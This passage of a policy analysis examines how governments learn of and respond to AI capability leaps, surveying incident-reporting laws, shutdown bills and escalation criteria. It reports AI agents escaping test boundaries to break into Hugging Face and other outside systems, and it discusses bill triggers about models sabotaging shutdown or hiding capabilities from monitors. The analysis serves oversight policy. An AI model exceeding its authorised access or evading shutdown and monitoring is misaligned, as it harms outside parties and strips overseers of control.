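It is still unclear whether OpenAI informed the government. For *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, Combs (2026) asked the FBI, the White House cyber office and OpenAI. The FBI declined to comment, and the other two had not replied by 23 July. OpenAI's disclosure and its July updates mention contacts with Hugging Face, a software vendor and the owners of other affected services, but no public authority. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, asked OpenAI again in August. Its reply of 31 August, six weeks after the disclosure,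 named no government body, according to Casar (2026). OpenAI may still have told an agency in confidence.

Casar's letter also shows that someone could have raised the alarm much earlier. Drawing on later technical reports, he wrote that agents had first got past OpenAI's internet boundary on 26 May, and that the company's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July. The tests continued each time. During some of those weeks, officials were working with OpenAI on the release of GPT-5.6, one of the models involved. Reviewing a model's capabilities evidently does not tell the government whether the developer can contain it.

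Other disclosures followed within weeks. Anthropic confirmed that its models had broken into outside systems three times (Forlini). In early August, Meta became the third large developer to admit such a breach, which it blamed on a misconfiguration by an outside testing company (Fortune, 2026). On 4 August, AISI reported that agents running on GPT-5.6 had taken two unsanctioned actions involving real external accounts and services during cybersecurity tests (Office of Representative Casar). In September, OpenAI confirmed an earlier incident in which its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, but only after Reuters had reported the story (Nolan, 2026).

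### What governments did about them

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, the White House said that the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, was monitoring the situation, and lawmakers proposed bills the same week (Reuters, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would let federal officials order a shutdown, and a bipartisan bill from six House members would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. Before the disclosure, Senator Mark Warner had proposed that developers submit such models to the NSA for testing.

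OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington the following week, pressing for the quick release of a new model. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) identified it as the model that had attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI said the same day that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in the break-in. The unreleased model involved was an internal research prototype, which the company had since deactivated and encrypted.

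For the rest of the summer, visible government activity in the US was mostly correspondence. On 3 August, the Republican chair and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). Fifteen state attorneys general also asked for information. None of these requests had the force of a subpoena, so OpenAI could choose what to hand over.

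OpenAI brought in outside investigators from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Casar objected that the company had picked them itself and given them six days of supervised access, covering only events from 26 June to 13 July. On 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) also complained, citing the New York Times, that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit and allowed data on only a single week. That is a shorter period than the one Casar gave.

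No US rule specified what OpenAI should have reported, or to whom. Axios reported on the same day that the White House framework had no public standard for reporting incidents and that Congress had not passed a law defining one. State laws did not cover what had happened at Hugging Face. The EU's AI Act does require providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

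On 29 September, 70 days after OpenAI's disclosure, Trump signed an accord at the White House with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, as well as Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The voluntary steps include each company setting up "robust internal controls", having an independent external auditor check them, and creating a board committee to consider the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The matters it covers include unintended access to other systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

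Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it. Earlier that day he had promised never to "stifle" AI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. But each company's audit reports go to a committee of its own board. If an auditor found that agents were getting past a company's internet boundary, none of the steps would bring that finding to a government official.

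### Which links held

In April notice worked well, but it depended on Anthropic's goodwill. In July it failed because OpenAI did not know what its own agents were doing, and even a willing company can report only what it has noticed. The FBI heard about the attack because the victim happened to be a competent technology firm that detected the intrusion, whereas a hospital might have taken months to detect it.

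The strongest part of the government response in April was AISI's assessment, which drew on staff and tests that the UK had funded since 2023. But the assessment also depended on early access to the model, which Anthropic gave voluntarily. No government published a comparable assessment of the July break-in before the accord. The most detailed outside account of it came from researchers whom OpenAI had chosen.

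Officials mostly improvised their decisions. Nobody had named the Treasury as lead agency for a leap in AI capability. Bessent acted because banks were an obvious target and he was responsible for them, and he had the standing to summon their chief executives. That would be harder to repeat for a model that was dangerous in biology, since no cabinet member has the same influence over the world's laboratories. In July nobody visibly took the same role. Kratsios monitored the situation, the FBI stayed silent, and the agencies with duties under the June order were busy with a framework for models awaiting release. That framework would not have covered OpenAI's prototype, because the period of government access is counted back from a planned release and the company had no plan to release it.

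Officials barely needed legal authority over Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had already restricted it. After the July break-in, OpenAI shut down the prototype and tightened its own controls, so the government never had to test whether it could order those steps. The bank briefing took governments only hours, but their clearinghouse for repairing software was not due until day 86, and companies in Project Glasswing did the early repair work.

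Public communication was patchy in both cases. AISI published practical advice that any organisation could read. US officials privately briefed five large banks two months before the executive order directed CISA to help smaller ones. In July, Hugging Face and OpenAI told the public what had happened.

### Flexible or ad hoc?

The administration defends voluntary arrangements first on economic grounds. The order's opening section attributes American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and to the government's refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It presents cooperation with companies as the way to deploy secure technology quickly. Sacks argued that Mythos was not an existential threat as long as people used AI tools to strengthen their defences, and Wiles wrote that innovators, not bureaucracy, should drive safe deployment, according to Sarkari Forms.

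The events of spring also support a practical argument for flexibility. Nobody in January could have written a good statute about Mythos. Bessent warned the banks without one, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave the government access to models before release without a legal duty to do so. A voluntary scheme can change as soon as the tests do. Companies may also be more candid if they do not fear a penalty for what they reveal, although OpenAI's conduct over the summer is evidence against this.

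On 3 August, in the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), five Democratic senators called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and asked for a framework in law. According to CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks*, they complained that officials had been passive about the Hugging Face break-in but had overreached in suspending Anthropic's models in June. The senators accepted that real security concerns may have justified the suspension, but objected that no one outside the government could tell what standard it had applied or predict when it would suspend models again.

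They added that unpredictability would push customers towards Chinese models. They noted that a Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension, but this is weak evidence because share prices move for many reasons. Their better example was that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the attack because the safeguards on American models hindered its work. But those safeguards were the developers' own, and the senators could only suggest that fear of the government had made companies overcautious.

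Officials had to improvise in the first week in April and did it rather well, so criticizing them for improvising then is unfair. The criticism is harder to dismiss by late July, 105 days after the Mythos announcement, when agencies still had no agreed way to learn of a loss of control. Congress shares the blame. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) points out that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI safety law despite years of bipartisan efforts, and quotes a Democratic congressman complaining of "far too much confusion" over White House vetting.

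The senators asked the administration to explain within 30 days which officials decide whether to restrict a model, what legal authority and criteria they use, and how a company can appeal. That period ended on 2 September. A week later, Axios's sources still could not say how a developer was supposed to engage with the government.

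## How would a government learn that a leap had happened?

The US government heard about Mythos Preview from its developer and about the July break-in from the victim. No government system produced either warning. Officials could also learn of a leap from their own tests, a legally required report, a worried employee or intelligence work. Some of these channels can give weeks of warning, while others give none. A developer can decline to use several of them.

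### Briefings and testing agreements

A private briefing from the company that trained the model can come earliest, because that company is usually the first to learn what the model can do. But the company chooses when to give the briefing, who hears it, and what to leave out.

Testing agreements let officials check the company's account. CAISI and AISI both use them, but developers join voluntarily and the tests focus on models heading for release. Meta had still not joined the US review in late June 2026 (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). Two months later, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to every AI model but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*), so outsiders cannot tell whose models the NSA would miss.

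### Pre-release access under Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of June 2026 gave this kind of testing a procedure. Its text in the Federal Register implies five steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials measure the model's cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark, which is a standard set of tests.
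3. The NSA director decides whether the model passes a threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA.
4. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

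The developer can decline at any step. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking would not qualify even if it could help design a biological virus or run an AI research programme. If a company has no release planned, as with OpenAI's prototype, there is no date for giving officials access, although the company may come forward voluntarily.

Little is known about how the framework works in practice. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is not classified, but it was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to the UK because AISI's assessment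 in April depended on early access to an American model.

De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) adds that no one has defined when the 30-day clock starts, what would justify an extension, or what happens when time runs out. She wants officials to publish a threshold and keep only the test methods secret, as they did when export rules listed the encryption key lengths that needed a licence. A developer could then tell, before training finished, whether to call the government. But a developer could also aim to stay just below the threshold, which De Mooy concedes is possible with thresholds based on computing power. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that secrecy leaves no outside expert able to catch a mistake, because the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it.

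The scheme may be less voluntary than the order implies. Two weeks after the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats the export controls as an implicit threat to every developer. Such pressure gives a company a good reason to contact the government before a release, but also a reason to keep a strong model in-house, where it needs no approval.

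### What the law requires developers to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

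- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour), and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
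- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A new capability that has harmed no one fits none of these, so Mythos Preview's hacking ability would not by itself have required an incident report.

SB 53 has a slower channel that does cover unreleased models. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the same office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. But the summary covers only risks from the company's own use, so a developer that considers a model safe for its own use can say little about what other people could do with it. A leap can also happen between two summaries. Mythos Preview was used internally for 42 days, and a period of that length has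 slightly less than an even chance of including a quarterly deadline.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Large developers will have to notify the state within 72 hours of identifying a qualifying safety incident, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). A worrying test result would probably not trigger the duty to notify, because that duty starts with an incident.

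The EU AI Act places two relevant duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls into this category. Both duties have applied since August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model reaches the threshold or the provider learns that it will. This notice can arrive before training ends, but it shows only how much computing went into the model. A developer can also produce a leap through cheap improvements after the main training run, as De Mooy notes in her criticism of computing thresholds.

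Article 55 requires these providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law, but not a discovery in a laboratory. The definition also applies only to AI systems, meaning products built around a model, while the duty to report falls on providers of models. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* criticises this mismatch. Because the Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, whether it applies to models used only in-house is open to dispute.

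The U.S. House of Representatives' bill H.R. 9477, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would require developers of designated models to report to the Commerce Department within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that a reportable event had occurred. Capabilities that could materially help people attack important software or acquire biological, chemical or nuclear weapons would be reportable, even if no one had been harmed and the model had not been released. If the bill had been law in February, and Anthropic had recognised Mythos Preview's abilities by the first day of internal use, its report would have been due on 3 March, five weeks before the public announcement.

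To encourage companies to be candid, the bill would also bar any government from using a report's contents to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, though officials could use them to respond to a danger. Failing to report could cost a developer up to $2 million a day.

The bill is weakest on automated AI research. A developer would have to report that a model can materially speed up AI research only if the model had shown this "when unprompted". Developers normally tell their models what to work on, so a company could argue that a model which ran hundreds of experiments on instruction did not count. Phrases such as "could materially enable" also leave much to the developer's judgement, so a cautious company might report every new model and a reluctant one almost nothing. In July the bill was still with a House committee, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting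 Act* (2026).

| Rule | Status | Deadline | Covers a new capability that has harmed no one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, incident report | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | No, unless the model deceives its developer |
| SB 53, internal-use summary | In force | Usually every three months | Only if the developer sees a catastrophic risk in its own use |
| RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Probably not |
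| EU AI Act, Article 52 | In force | Two weeks | No, it reveals computing power only |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | Without undue delay | No |
| H.R. 9477 | Proposed | Seven days | Yes, with a gap for AI research |

### Proposals to close the gap

In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) asked whether a laboratory that found a dangerous new capability would tell the world, tell the government in confidence, or quietly fix the problem. They proposed a voluntary national hub to receive such reports. A hub of this kind could give early warning of dual-use capabilities, which help both defenders and attackers, and could work much like the way security researchers already report software flaws. A developer or outside tester would tell a coordinator in confidence, who would check the claim and alert the agencies and companies able to prepare defences. The hub would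 help employees and testers who do not know whom to call, but a developer that preferred silence could ignore it.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, aims to speed up incident notice by requiring developers to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Unlike SB 53, it would count a loss of control even if nobody was injured, so OpenAI's July break-in would probably have qualified. If the 72 hours had started at the first signs in OpenAI's logs, the deadline would have fallen on 21–22 July, no earlier than the day the company told the public. A 24-hour deadline would have given officials notice a day or two sooner, but the bill reserves that deadline for imminent danger to life. No deadline would have helped in the preceding weeks unless OpenAI had understood its own security alerts.

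Inspectors stationed inside an AI company could alert the government to a leap without waiting for the company to report it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. Under the FRONTIER Act's less intrusive proposal, the largest developers would hire licensed outside organisations to assess them continuously, including their internal use of models. These organisations could demand unredacted records and interviews with staff. They would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. However, they would have to report only every six months, so the government might learn of a leap months after it happened. A permanent inspector in direct contact with an agency could report it the same day. Companies would worry about leaks of trade secrets, and governments would have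 to find inspectors who understood the research but did not hope to work for the company later.

The auditors promised under the September accord between Trump and the developers are a weaker version of this. Six companies have each agreed to hire an auditor and form internal teams to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

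Employees may be the best source on an unreleased model, since they can speak up at any time without waiting for an incident. California's SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Legislators removed contractors from the protected group, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, even though outside testers may know a model's dangerous abilities well. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that New York's final law contains no whistleblower protection. Even legally protected employees have reasons to keep quiet, such as loyalty to colleagues, company shares, and doubt about whether a surprising result is real.

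### Foreign developers and open-weight models

A Chinese company that trains a powerful model for its own use has no duty to report it to the American or British government. Intelligence agencies can look for large purchases of chips, new data centres, unusual hiring or a sudden halt in published research, and they may intercept communications. Most of these signs show how much a developer is spending, which is a poor guide to what its model can do. Officials may get better warning from tracking American models. If foreign developers usually match these some months later, officials can estimate roughly when a leap by an American developer will be repeated abroad. This method fails if a foreign developer makes the leap first.

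A government may first learn of a leap in an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, when the model is released. Officials then start testing it at the same time as everyone else, and nobody can recall the copies. They can still learn a great deal from testing, but they get no time to repair software before attackers have the model. The White House framework reportedly excludes open-weight models. Outsiders may also modify such a model until it passes a dangerous threshold that the original did not reach. H.R. 9477 would extend its reporting duty to people who do this, but an anonymous group abroad would be unlikely to comply.

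### A worked case: a model used only internally

Suppose in January 2027 a large AI developer in California starts using a new model internally. Ten days later, the company's tests show that the model can do most of its research engineers' work many times faster than they can. The model follows instructions, nobody has been harmed, and the company has no plans to release it. The table counts days from first internal use.

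| Channel | When the government would hear | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Company briefing | Any day, or never | The company decides |
| Testing agreements with CAISI or AISI | No set date | They centre on models heading for release |
| Executive Order 14409 | No set date | No release to count back from, and the benchmark tests only cyber capabilities |
| SB 53, incident report | Never | No incident has occurred |
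| SB 53, internal-use summary | Between day 10 and about day 100 | Only if the company has assessed the risk from internal use |
| SB 53, protected employee | Any day, or never | The employee must see a specific and substantial danger |
| RAISE Act | Probably never | No incident has occurred |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Possibly before day 0 | Only if the Act covers the model, and the notice would not describe its abilities |
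| Auditor under the September accord | No set date | The audit goes to the company's board |
| H.R. 9477, if enacted | By day 17 | Only if the model showed the ability "unprompted" |
| FRONTIER Act verifier, if enacted | Within about six months | Reports may be that far apart |

Under current American law, the only report the company might have to make on this model is the quarterly summary to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office must restrict access to these summaries. SB 53 allows the office to share incident reports and employees' reports with the federal government but does not mention the summaries, so even one filed correctly and on time might never reach federal officials. If the model had shortened the doubling time of AI capabilities to 30 days, capabilities would grow eightfold in the three months between summaries.

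## What would count as an AI emergency?

If federal officials do hear about the research model in the January 2027 example, someone must decide whether it is an emergency. Most legal definitions will be of little help, because legislators tend to write them around visible damage, such as a flood or a failed power grid. The model hasn't caused any damage yet, and any harm depends on what people later do with it, which could be weeks or years away, or might never happen.

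National risk planning has a similar gap. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those officials judge rarer than once in 100,000 years. It would therefore omit a leap in AI capability that nobody expects until the 2030s.

### How laws and bills word the trigger

The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 does not define an emergency. The president declares one and names the statutes whose powers he intends to use. He could therefore treat an unreleased AI model as an emergency on the day he heard of it, or take no action for a year.

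Under the UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, an emergency includes any event or situation that "threatens serious damage to human welfare". The Act lists the kinds of damage that count, such as loss of life and disruption to energy, money, communications or health services. The government may make emergency regulations if such a situation exists or is imminent and the need is urgent. Because a threat is enough, ministers could act before anyone was hurt. A model able to disable hospitals might qualify if attackers were about to get hold of it. A model that only speeds up AI research would be much harder to fit into the list.

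Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the homeland security secretary could give orders to a developer only after determining that "a covered incident has occurred". There are four kinds:

- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model's unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
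- A model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second requires visible harm, so the bill would catch some dangers early. The fourth is very broad. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes it as a risky action that the developer did not intend, but the bill does not require the action to be risky. All four involve misbehaviour, so they would not cover a model that finds thousands of software flaws because it was told to.

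The bill also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so government lawyers could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents left that environment. OpenAI could reply that the bill doesn't require "other structured testing" to take place in a controlled environment. The bill covers only technology that a company makes available to others, which would probably exclude OpenAI's internal prototype and the January 2027 model.

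British MPs have also proposed a shutdown power. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, which the Commons had not considered by 3 June 2026, would require a minister to have "reasonable grounds to believe" that someone or something has compromised an important network, that an AI system contributed, and that the compromise poses a catastrophic risk. Reasonable grounds are a fairly low standard of proof, and the catastrophe need not have happened. But a network must already be compromised, and the AI system must be available to many people in the UK or to essential services. The amendment would also require reports to Parliament every six months on possible causes of emergencies, including the development of systems that can escape human oversight. Ministers would therefore have to report such a leap in capability even if they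 could not use the shutdown power because no network had been compromised.

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in autumn 2026 would let the government block a model before it caused harm. The government could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A federal judge would then decide whether to halt the model, according to BagheeraAltered's *Anthropic wrote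 its own AI safety bill* (2026).

Proving imminence would be difficult. Even AISI's April 2026 evaluation of Mythos Preview might not have persuaded a judge that a billion-dollar loss was imminent, because it showed a threat only to small, weakly defended networks.

In June, Anthropic had proposed a looser standard that would let governments block models posing a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Quartz (2026) reported that the June framework also had a fourth category of risk, AI-accelerated AI development. That category is not among the October draft's three causes, although a company spokesperson said the bill represented the June proposals. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to revise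 the bill after safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

A law can define "imminent" more loosely. The FRONTIER Act, in the July text before the U.S. House of Representatives, defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. Under this definition, officials could argue that the risk is present as soon as a dangerous model exists.

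The table applies five of these texts to three cases. The verdicts are readings of the wording, and no court has tested them.

| Text | Trigger | Mythos Preview in internal use | OpenAI's July break-in | The January 2027 research model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act | Undefined | If the president chooses | If the president chooses | If the president chooses |
| Civil Contingencies Act | A situation that threatens serious damage | Arguable | Unlikely | Unlikely |
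| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred | No | Disputable | No |
| Amendment NC12 | A compromised network poses a catastrophic risk | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent catastrophic risk from three causes | Arguable | Unlikely | No |

Only the law with no definition clearly reaches all three.

### Eight criteria for escalating an incident

In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to define more precisely when a country should raise an AI incident with other countries. They drew 27 candidate dimensions from SB 53, the EU AI Act and its code of practice, and incident rules in fields such as health, banking, aviation and nuclear safety. They chose criteria based on relevance to the decision, precedents in other frameworks, and whether officials could apply them with the information they would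 realistically have.

Eight criteria survived. Officials work through them in order:

1. *Was AI a causal factor?* If officials are fairly confident that it was not, they discard the case. If they are unsure, they keep it open while they find out more.
2. *Is the system in scope?* The framework excludes no field, even military use.
3. *Has an immediate trigger been met?* If so, they escalate at once.
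4. *Is the incident part of a pattern?* If so, they assess the related incidents together.
5. *Has harm reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)* on a five-level scale developed at MIT? If so, they escalate.
6. *Does stopping the spread across borders require international coordination?* If so, they escalate.
7. *Will irreversible harm have consequences in other countries?* If so, they escalate.
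8. *Has a near miss or hazard exposed a risk that safeguards do not adequately cover?* If so, they send other countries an alert, which is a lesser step.

The immediate triggers in the third criterion work like the short list of diseases that countries must always report to the World Health Organization. There are three: a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; the weights of a dangerous model have got out and nobody has confirmed that they are contained; or the developer cannot confirm that it can intervene in, correct or shut down a system. SB 53 usually requires an injury, but none of these triggers does. Gomez and colleagues object to that requirement because a developer that knows its weights have got out cannot see what happens next.

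For the seventh criterion, officials ask whether anyone can halt the harmful process, whether the developer can regain control, whether engineers can restore the earlier technical state, and whether society can recover. For each of these four layers of recovery, they estimate *D*, the share of the change that nobody can undo, from 0 to 1. If control is lost for good, *D* is 1 for that layer and every later one. Officials base their first decision on the highest *D* consistent with the early evidence and revise it as they learn more.

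Gomez and colleagues tested the framework on ten documented incidents, rating five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". One alert concerned Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where security researchers got into an exposed database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Only the eighth criterion can produce an alert, so the case must have passed the first two and met none of the conditions for escalation. The only harm was potential, from what a malicious visitor could have done with the same access. Ten cases are a small sample, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might make some of the judgements differently.

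The July break-in shows how much an incident's score can depend on when it is assessed. On 13 July the third criterion would have required escalation, because OpenAI did not know that its agents were in Hugging Face's systems and could hardly have confirmed that it could stop them. But nobody could have applied the criterion that day, because nobody yet knew whose agents they were. By late July OpenAI had deactivated the prototype, and the same break-in would probably have warranted only an alert.

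A leap in capability without an incident is even less likely to qualify as an emergency. Officials start the process when they detect an incident, and Gomez and colleagues deliberately left novelty out of the criteria because it does not justify escalation by itself. At best, Mythos Preview's abilities might have counted as a hazard and led to an alert.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is an agreement to take a specific measure if a model reaches a certain result on a test of a dangerous capability. Developers have adopted such commitments voluntarily. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the commitments appeal to governments because they specify who will act and how, without anyone having to predict when a model will reach that result.

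Executive Order 14409 contains a weak trigger for emergency action, because a developer whose model passes the classified threshold can still decline to give officials access. A stronger trigger might require the developer to delay release by 30 days and CISA to warn hospitals and utilities if a model completes AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in at least half of its attempts.

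Small choices in such a rule can change when it is triggered. The version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in April succeeded in three of ten attempts and would not have set off this trigger, but the newer version, with six successes, would have. If the rule had required only one success, the first version would have set it off a month earlier. Ten attempts also leave much to luck, since a model whose true success rate is 50% has about a 38% chance of succeeding four times or fewer.

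The main difficulty is that developers' published thresholds differ substantially, and outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. The same test result may require one company to hold back its model but not require a rival to act. Each company also runs the tests that could delay its own product. Mengesha and colleagues add that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, can block action altogether, as it has in climate negotiations.

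They want governments to harmonise the thresholds, verify the results and enforce the commitments. The FRONTIER Act would do part of this by requiring large developers to publish their thresholds and have a third party assess the risk of exceeding them. Developers would still choose the thresholds, subject to minimum requirements from the Commerce Department.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would define incidents separately for each frontier system rather than by a common threshold. Before deploying a system, its developer would write a "national security case" explaining why it is safe. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. This would catch some leaps that have hurt nobody. For example, if a company had claimed that its model could not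 break into a well-defended network, it would have to report a new test showing that the model could. However, a vaguely worded case would be harder to contradict, and a model used only in-house might never need a case.

Governments can also prepare in ways that help wherever the threshold turns out to be. In a pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated government capabilities under several strategies, from cautious to risk-tolerant, and the rankings were nearly the same under most of them. If further ratings confirm this, officials could start building the capabilities before agreeing on a threshold. The evidence is thin, because the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice.

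### How sure must officials be?

Officials will rarely be certain that a warning is right. Let *p* be the chance that it is, *L* the loss that acting would avert, and *C* the cost of acting. On average, acting pays when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. All the figures in the table are invented. *L* is $50 billion, and each measure is assumed to avert the whole loss.

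| Measure | Cost | Pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Send government testers to the developer | $50 million | 0.1% |
| Delay the release | $2 billion | 4% |
| Restrict the model to vetted users | $10 billion | 20% |
| Shut the model down | $40 billion | 80% |

Suppose the government's advisers give estimates of *p* that range from 5% to 40%. All of them should support sending testers and delaying the release, and none should support a shutdown. They need to settle their disagreement only if they are considering the restriction to vetted users.

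This is the case for graded responses, in which officials can take cheap steps on weak evidence but need stronger evidence for expensive ones. A single trigger for every measure rules out grading. If a judge took "imminent" to mean that a catastrophe was more likely than not, the government could not delay a release when *p* was 30%, even though the delay would cost $2 billion and avert an expected loss of $15 billion.

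The AI Kill Switch Act recognises the principle but applies it unevenly. When writing rules for companies, the secretary would have to consider requiring them to be able to respond to evidence of a credible risk with graded measures, such as slowing a model or disabling one capability. The secretary's orders would also have to be proportionate, but the secretary could give them only after an incident had occurred.

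The calculation leaves out the value of waiting for evidence. Suppose only a shutdown can prevent the loss, but a delay gives testers time to establish for certain whether the warning is right. At a *p* of 30%, an immediate shutdown costs $40 billion and averts an expected loss of $15 billion, for an average net loss of $25 billion. If officials instead delay first and shut the model down only if tests confirm the danger, they spend $2 billion on the delay in every case and have a 30% chance of gaining a net $10 billion from the shutdown. That leaves them $1 billion ahead on average. Delaying first comes out ahead on average whenever *p* is above 20%, compared with 80% for an immediate shutdown.

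Waiting is valuable only while officials still have a choice. They can end a delay at any time, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. Gomez and colleagues start their framework from the worst plausible estimate because of a 1974 result by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed that uncertainty makes it worth giving up some benefit to avoid an irreversible step.

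False alarms have a further cost, because companies and the public may ignore the next warning. If acting on a wrong warning adds a cost *F*, then *p* must be above (*C* + *F*)/(*L* + *F*) to justify acting. With an invented *F* of $5 billion, the threshold rises from 4% to about 13% for a delay, but only from 80% to 82% for a shutdown. The risk of losing credibility is therefore a better argument against frequent small interventions than against rare large ones. Officials can reduce *F* by taking the cheapest steps quietly, since a visit by testers that finds nothing need not alarm anyone.

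The loss averted may also be smaller than it looks. If a rival is likely to release an equally capable model three months later, a delay only postpones the danger, and *L* is just the harm defenders can prevent by repairing software in those three months. *C* also falls mostly on the developer and its customers, while *L* falls on everyone, so a company weighing only its own losses will require a higher *p* to justify a delay than the public should.

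### Fixed triggers and discretion

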